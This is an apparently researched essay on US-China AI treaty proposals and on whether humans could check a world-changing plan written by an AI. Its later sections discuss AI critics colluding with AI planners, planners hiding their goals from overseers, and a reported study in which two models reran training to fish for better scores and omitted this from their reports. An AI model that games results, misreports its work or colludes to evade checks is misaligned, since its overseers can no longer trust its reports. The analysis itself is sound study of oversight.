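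Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan gives the two countries no moderate way to handle an ordinary disagreement. If one thought the other was acting unsafely, it could only complain or destroy the other's most valuable investments, and the other would then retaliate in kind. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". MIRI's draft at least gives a government five days to explain itself before the council takes up a dispute. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules pressure governments without risking anyone's whole economy.

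Plan A also requires the two countries to agree on how fast they may grow. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, America's would grow about ninefold relative to China's in ten years. The governments therefore limit the number of robots and chips each may build. *Plan A by AI 2040* calls this the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious formula for dividing the permits.

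Some critics doubt that China would keep such a bargain. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop others from enforcing its obligations. American companies would then obey the rules while Chinese ones did not. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog adds that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would still slow America down. This is a good objection to any deal that relies on trust, but it is weaker against one that puts American inspectors in Chinese data centres and ends the American slowdown as soon as they find a serious violation. It also assumes that Beijing values slowing America down more than reducing the chance of disaster.

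Other sceptics think politicians would never adopt such a plan. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that Plan A assumes American leaders will come to see AI and China as a single problem. The reader thought a frightened government might take over the AI companies instead. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but believe that leaders would act if they understood the danger.

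### Racing and sabotage

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Overseers could understand this plan about as well as Stimson understood the original project, since it consists of money, chips, electricity and researchers. But it lacks an account of what happens after AGI is reached, and the Manhattan Project's overseers had no such account for the bomb either. The American lead in AI is also much shorter than the atomic monopoly was, and a country that finished first would still have to know how to control what it had built.

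A crash programme might not stay secret either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that existing data centres contain Chinese components that could let Beijing spy on or sabotage them, and that replacing the suppliers would take years. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, wants America to beat China commercially and militarily, but he told a House committee that "the superintelligence race cannot be won – only survived". He was open to a narrow deal with China on superintelligence if each side could verify it.

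Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction in 2025, partly as an alternative to such a crash programme. Rivals would spy on any attempt to build superintelligence, disrupt it with cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb its data centres. Any general could follow the logic of deterrence, and the plan needs no treaty.

Deciding when to attack is the hard part. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether a training run had crossed the line. Envisioning's *Mutually Assured Compute*, an entry in an online glossary, adds that a secret project might escape attack, and that a government might accept the damage if it believed it was about to win. An attack might also come too late, because a finished model can be copied to another building. Threats of attack can delay a project, but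 they don't help anyone learn how to make AI safe in the meantime. Both treaty plans keep some version of these threats to punish cheating, MIRI's through "protective actions" and Plan A through kill switches.

### Where governments stood in December 2026

No international agreement limits how powerful an AI anyone may train. The United States and China have at least begun to discuss the subject. AI was on the agenda when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a newspaper column, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said two risks needed the leaders' attention: the use of AI as a weapon, and runaway AI. Both treaty plans are meant to prevent runaway AI.

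The summit led to a proposed dialogue on reducing AI risks, which is much more limited than an arms control negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want it to stay limited. They would have experts exchange advice on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and would exclude export controls. They note that a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled, and recommend sending technical experts along with senior officials. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, likewise calls his proposal of "AI safety in parallel" modest but vital. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would go a little further and use the talks to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement.

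The two governments' published strategies have less in common. The White House plan of July 2025 says America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that officials were still working through the plan's 103 recommendations in August 2026. China's plan, also published in July 2025, calls for international cooperation and opposes American dominance. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* finds that the two strategies are converging in practice, since both governments want their economies to adopt AI quickly. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a practical tool. If that is right, China would lose little by promising not to build superintelligence, but it may also see little reason to accept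 foreign inspectors to prevent something it isn't trying to do.

Some American legislators describe the danger in MIRI's terms. At the June 2025 hearing where Beall testified, Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats the country faces, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. Members of both parties expressed similar fears at a congressional roundtable in April 2026. Relations between the United States and China have still been tense. In September, American officials accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to The Information (2026).

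Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese developers build on American progress and so would slow down too. In November the AI Futures Project proposed requiring companies to disclose how they divide their computing power and to move some of it away from research. The same month, it announced that an intelligence explosion now looked likely in 2027. But in the Plan A scenario, the American president does not have to decide whether to approach China until 2028 or 2029.

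## Do the precedents refute the claim that a sufficient plan must be beyond human checking?

The Manhattan Project and the smallpox plan of 1966 each refute the broad claim that any plan with very large effects must be too complicated for its overseers to follow. Yudkowsky's narrower claim covers only plans that come from an AI and that people could not already carry out without one. Humans planned all four projects, so the projects can support a reply to him by analogy but are not counterexamples.

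### Yudkowsky's argument

The argument is in points 28 to 30 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Separated into steps, it runs:

1. An AGI will be smarter than people in whatever field they use it for, and will consider options that they would not think of.
2. Its proposals take effect in the real world, which people only partly understand, so they cannot tell by inspecting a proposal whether the effects will be good.
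3. Any pivotal act that is "not something we can go do right now" must draw on facts that the AGI has worked out and people have not. At the least, the AGI knows that a certain series of actions leads to the outcome people want.
4. People who lack those facts cannot work out all the results of that series of actions.
5. Therefore no output of an AGI is both checkable by humans and enough to save the world once they have checked it.

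The words "right now" in step 3 limit the argument to plans that people cannot yet carry out. If people could already carry out a plan that would end the acute risk period, overseers could check it like any other human plan. In 2022 Yudkowsky denied that such a plan existed. He argued that stopping everyone else from building AGI takes a great deal of power, and that the people who don't want to stop are about as capable as those who would stop them. He thought restraint by the leading developers would only gain time unless progress in chips and software halted everywhere. MIRI's later draft agreement proposes roughly such a halt. Governments could sign that agreement now, so the precedents apply much more directly to it than to anything an AGI might propose.

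The argument depends mostly on step 4, which does not follow from step 3. Someone who cannot find the combination of a lock can still test one in seconds. Step 4 also sets a stricter standard than necessary, since overseers need only be confident that none of the results is disastrous. A calculation that sets a limit, like the one for the atmosphere, can sometimes give them that confidence.

Yudkowsky has two reasons for thinking that people would fail anyway. He points out that nobody could guarantee the effects of a plan by an equally smart human who was trying to fool them. He also thinks that people would not know enough. People in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner would not understand why the air came out cold, because the design relies on physics they did not know. They could still build one and feel the air, so they could confirm the main effect without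 understanding it. Side effects would be much harder to check. Twentieth-century engineers knew why a refrigerator got cold, but they used CFCs for about forty years before Molina and Rowland worked out that the gas could damage the ozone layer.

### Nobody could simply build a bomb in 1939

History offers a good reply to step 4. In 1939 no government could build an atomic bomb either. Physicists had only just learned that uranium atoms split, and nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need or how to obtain it. Frisch and Peierls worked out part of how to build one in 1940. Other scientists then tested and corrected the figures in the reviews of 1941 and 1942, and Stimson and Marshall, who could not have done any of this work, read a report they could mostly follow. Those reviews were useful, which shows that people can sometimes check a plan that relies on facts they had not discovered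 themselves.

Yudkowsky can answer that "we" means all of humanity, including its best specialists. The reviewers had much the same training and ability as Frisch and Peierls, so they could redo the calculation once they had the idea. No human reviewer could do the same for the plan of an AGI that was far ahead of every specialist.

The overseers in 1942 could also do much of the checking after they had started, because a method that failed would waste only time and money. Yudkowsky thinks people must succeed on the "first critical try" with an AI able to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

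So the reviews show that experts can check a discovery they did not make, and that laymen can then follow the experts. But they cannot show whether the best human experts could follow something much more capable than themselves.

### Is checking easier than inventing?

The reply from 1939 is stronger if the bomb was typical in being easier to check than to invent. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that in almost any kind of research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation". If that holds for plans to end the acute risk period, a government could recognise a good plan even if it could not have written one.

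Christiano offers this as a lesson of experience and says he is mostly stating his disagreements without arguing for them. He also shares much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, and he agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks researchers can learn beforehand by using weaker AIs to test methods of checking and see which ones fail.

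Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, took a similar view in a December 2025 interview with Wiblin. He said researchers can already use trial and error to work on the problem of overseeing systems more capable than people. The interview also covered the main objection, that success with today's systems is not strong evidence about superhuman ones.

Christiano's rule has clear exceptions. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives one from computer science. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Checking a solution is reliably easier than finding one only among problems whose solutions are easy to check, and the post calls this narrower rule "a less impressive claim".

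Overseers can avoid this exception by demanding more from the planner. Whoever submits a program can also submit a proof that it stops, which can be checked mechanically. Similarly, overseers can refuse any plan whose author cannot show them why it should work, though they would then lose good plans that nobody could explain. Yudkowsky's claim amounts to saying that every sufficient plan from an AGI would be one of those. The history of bombs and vaccines cannot settle whether he is right, because that depends on what plans for AI could be found.

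### Does one act have to do everything?

Several small measures might be easier to check than one pivotal act, and Christiano thinks the search for such an act is misguided. He thinks AIs that do what people want could reduce the danger by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up resources that an AI with bad goals might have used to grow explosively. He adds that any laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence.

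In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch accepts that no AI weak enough to be safe could end the danger in one act. He takes this as a reason for no single institution to try. A laboratory that planned to burn everyone else's chips would frighten its rivals into racing to act first, and it would need staff willing to break into other companies' property. As an example of a better process, he imagines companies and governments each building parts of an "AI immune system". It would include a much more secure internet and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters to disable any hardware that seemed to be running a rogue AI.

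Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was scathing. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's example sounded milder only because it was vague. The criticism is fair. Critch admits that his example needs far more detail, and an overseer could not use it to answer even the question about steps and costs. The criticism applies much less to the draft agreement and Plan A, which give numbers for most of what they propose.

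Spreading the work over many steps makes a plan easier to oversee, because overseers can approve one step, watch what happens and stop if necessary, without having to predict everything in advance. The smallpox campaign worked this way. The nonproliferation regime is a less reassuring example, because governments understood each measure but nobody had a plan for the whole. If one AI proposed all the steps, it might know where they were leading even if no overseer did.

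### AI planners with AI critics

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes dividing the work among AIs as well. People state a goal and a budget. Several AI models draft different plans, and other models compare and criticise them. People choose a plan with the help of these criticisms. Separate systems then carry it out in small, limited tasks, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Because the system that writes a plan does not carry it out, the plan has to be written in a form that others can use. Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations.

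A written plan may still be too long for anyone to read. One reader of Drexler's post asked how his approach would work for a project to reverse aging with tiny machines. Another replied that the instructions might run to terabytes, and that people could not check any of them without other AIs. If so, humans would be choosing among summaries, and their understanding would depend on the honesty of the AIs doing the checking.

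MIRI's Nate Soares had already objected to an earlier version of Drexler's idea, in which developers would split AI into separate services. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he argued that either the separate parts would be too limited to matter, or developers would end up with "enough AGI in one of your siloes" to face the whole alignment problem inside it. He also expected someone else's undivided AI to end the world before the divided one could save it.

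Drexler's later proposal deals with the first possibility by allowing an AI of any ability to fill any role. That makes the second possibility more pressing, because an AI that can invent a sufficient plan may have goals of its own and could pursue them through what it writes. Drexler relies on the critics to notice this. He thinks that even superintelligent systems would find it hard to conspire if people kept them separate and varied.

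Yudkowsky expects AI designers and AI critics to succeed in colluding. In his example, one AI secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and designs a dangerous machine, and another, which secretly wants paperclips, has to check the design. If each could read the other's code well enough to trust its promises, the designer could offer the critic half the universe in exchange for approval. Today's models are far from being able to do this. But critics can also fail without colluding. Developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so the models may miss the same flaws.

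Goldman's test of a second opinion shows how much this matters. Suppose that one plan in a thousand would work, and that each AI critic approves 90 percent of the plans that would work and 1 percent of those that wouldn't.

| Who approved the plan | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|
| One critic | 8 percent |
| Two critics whose mistakes are unrelated | 89 percent |
| Two critics, the second as likely to pass the first one's mistakes as its correct approvals | 8 percent |
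| Two critics whose mistakes are unrelated, but the planner can get half its bad plans past each | 0.3 percent |

The second critic makes an enormous difference in the second row and none in the third. In the last row the critics are still independent, but their approval is weak evidence because the planner has learned what they look for. An overseer who saw only the two approvals could not tell which row applied.

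### How an AI planner would differ from the scientists of 1942

The scientists who planned the atomic bomb mostly shared their overseers' goal of winning the war. They also came from groups with competing interests, such as Lawrence's laboratory and DuPont. A general or a committee could question any of them in person and compare the answers.

Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists at Los Alamos, was a spy who was deceiving his colleagues. The bomb still worked, because the other physicists could check his calculations as well as he could check theirs, so the overseers could rely on the physics without relying on his loyalty.

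An AI planner far more capable than any human would remove that protection, because the only outsiders able to redo its work would be other AIs. Yudkowsky adds that such a planner could choose its answers to mislead people about its goals, and even about its intelligence. Christiano doubts that AIs would hide their abilities for long, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things and would select against any that held back. He also expects people to see many slightly weaker systems first. His argument is reasonable for abilities, but an AI could still hide its goals while showing how capable it was.

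Christiano has also argued that whatever training improves the planner should improve the AIs that supervise it too, since both can learn from the same data. This is the strongest reason to hope that checking could keep up. But it assumes that the supervisors report what they know, which raises the same problem for them as for the planner.

Past attempts to check people who meant to deceive are not encouraging. Iraq and the Soviet Union both hid weapons programmes for years, although the people hiding them were no cleverer than those looking. The comparison is loose, because the inspectors were searching for secret buildings, while an overseer would already have the plan. But it suggests that whether a plan can be checked may depend more on the planner's honesty than on the plan's complexity.

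Yudkowsky himself evidently doesn't think that the solution must be too complex for people to use. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build a safe superintelligence in about six months. Readers could trust that textbook because its writers had already tried the ideas and survived, but an untested AGI might write one that looks just the same.

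### One model, two kinds of result

Two findings from 2026 show how much checking AI work depends on the task. The first concerns the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939 about formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a formula stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and is not zero, no two inputs give the same output, so the formula can always be reversed.

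On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that this was false. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he had used the company's model Fable 5. The counterexample fits in three lines:

F(x, y, z) has three parts:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone with a pocket calculator can confirm that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Showing that the determinant is −2 everywhere takes more algebra but is routine. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains why the formula was so hard to find. About 1,300 terms in the determinant have to cancel, far more than the number of adjustable coefficients, so a blind search was very unlikely to succeed.

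Other people checked the result the same day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently confirmed it with a proof-checking program. A geometric explanation of why the formula works came only afterwards, and Tao still finds one step of it somewhat miraculous. So people could be certain that the formula was right before they understood why it worked. They also didn't need to trust Fable, because they could test the formula itself.

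This is a counterexample to step 4 as a general rule. An AI found something that people had failed to find for 87 years, and they checked it in a day. But the finding has no real-world consequences that anyone needed to foresee, so it doesn't count against step 2.

The other finding involves the same model. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new way of training AI, then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Fable's method produced no gain. Owen and Bye credit Sol's method with 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after allowing for how much it slowed training.

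Both models overstated what they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol did not mention its reruns. Both models also presented borrowed ideas as new. Owen and Bye aren't sure whether to call this cheating or confusion, and they note that the reports contained few direct falsehoods; the problems were mostly omissions.

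They did catch it, which counts in Christiano's favour. But they had the models' working notes, a human result to compare against and the expertise to go through every claim. A reader with only the finished reports would have had a much harder time. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that reviewers found such problems in 114 of 135 papers written by AI, and that the study showed the limits of checking only the final manuscript. Human experts could still outdo these models at research, so the models' faults are weak evidence of what a more capable planner would do. They do show that developers have not yet trained even today's models to report their work honestly.

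### Which of them does a plan for world affairs resemble?

A world-changing plan mostly resembles the research report. Nobody can define success in world affairs as exactly as the Jacobian conjecture defines a counterexample. The plan's effects depend on how governments and companies respond, and some of them will try to defeat it. Overseers cannot try the plan several times under the same conditions to see whether a good result was luck. They would also be reading the planner's own account of the evidence, so they would have to worry about what it omitted.

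Parts of such a plan can still be checked without trusting their source. Equations give the work needed to enrich uranium and the cut in CFC emissions that would stop the gas building up. An overseer who checked either calculation could safely accept it, even from an AI or an enemy. The same might be true of a software repair that came with a proof, or of a vaccine that passed a trial. People could then assemble these parts into a plan of their own and judge its politics as they would a treaty's.

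Yudkowsky would call such a plan a "pivotal weak act" if AI helped with it, and he holds that there are none. His main evidence is that people have looked for one without success. That deserves some weight, but a search at the start of 1939 for ways to destroy a city with a single aircraft would also have found nothing usable.

Alignment research, the part that matters most to several AI plans, including Plan A, can be checked by tests only in some areas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Every one of these faults had public tests, so the methods could be judged by their scores. Chen and colleagues contrast this with tasks that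 have to be judged by fallible humans, where an AI's errors can pass unnoticed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks where success is easy to verify from the much broader work of research. There is still no reliable test for hidden goals, the difficulty at the centre of Plan A.
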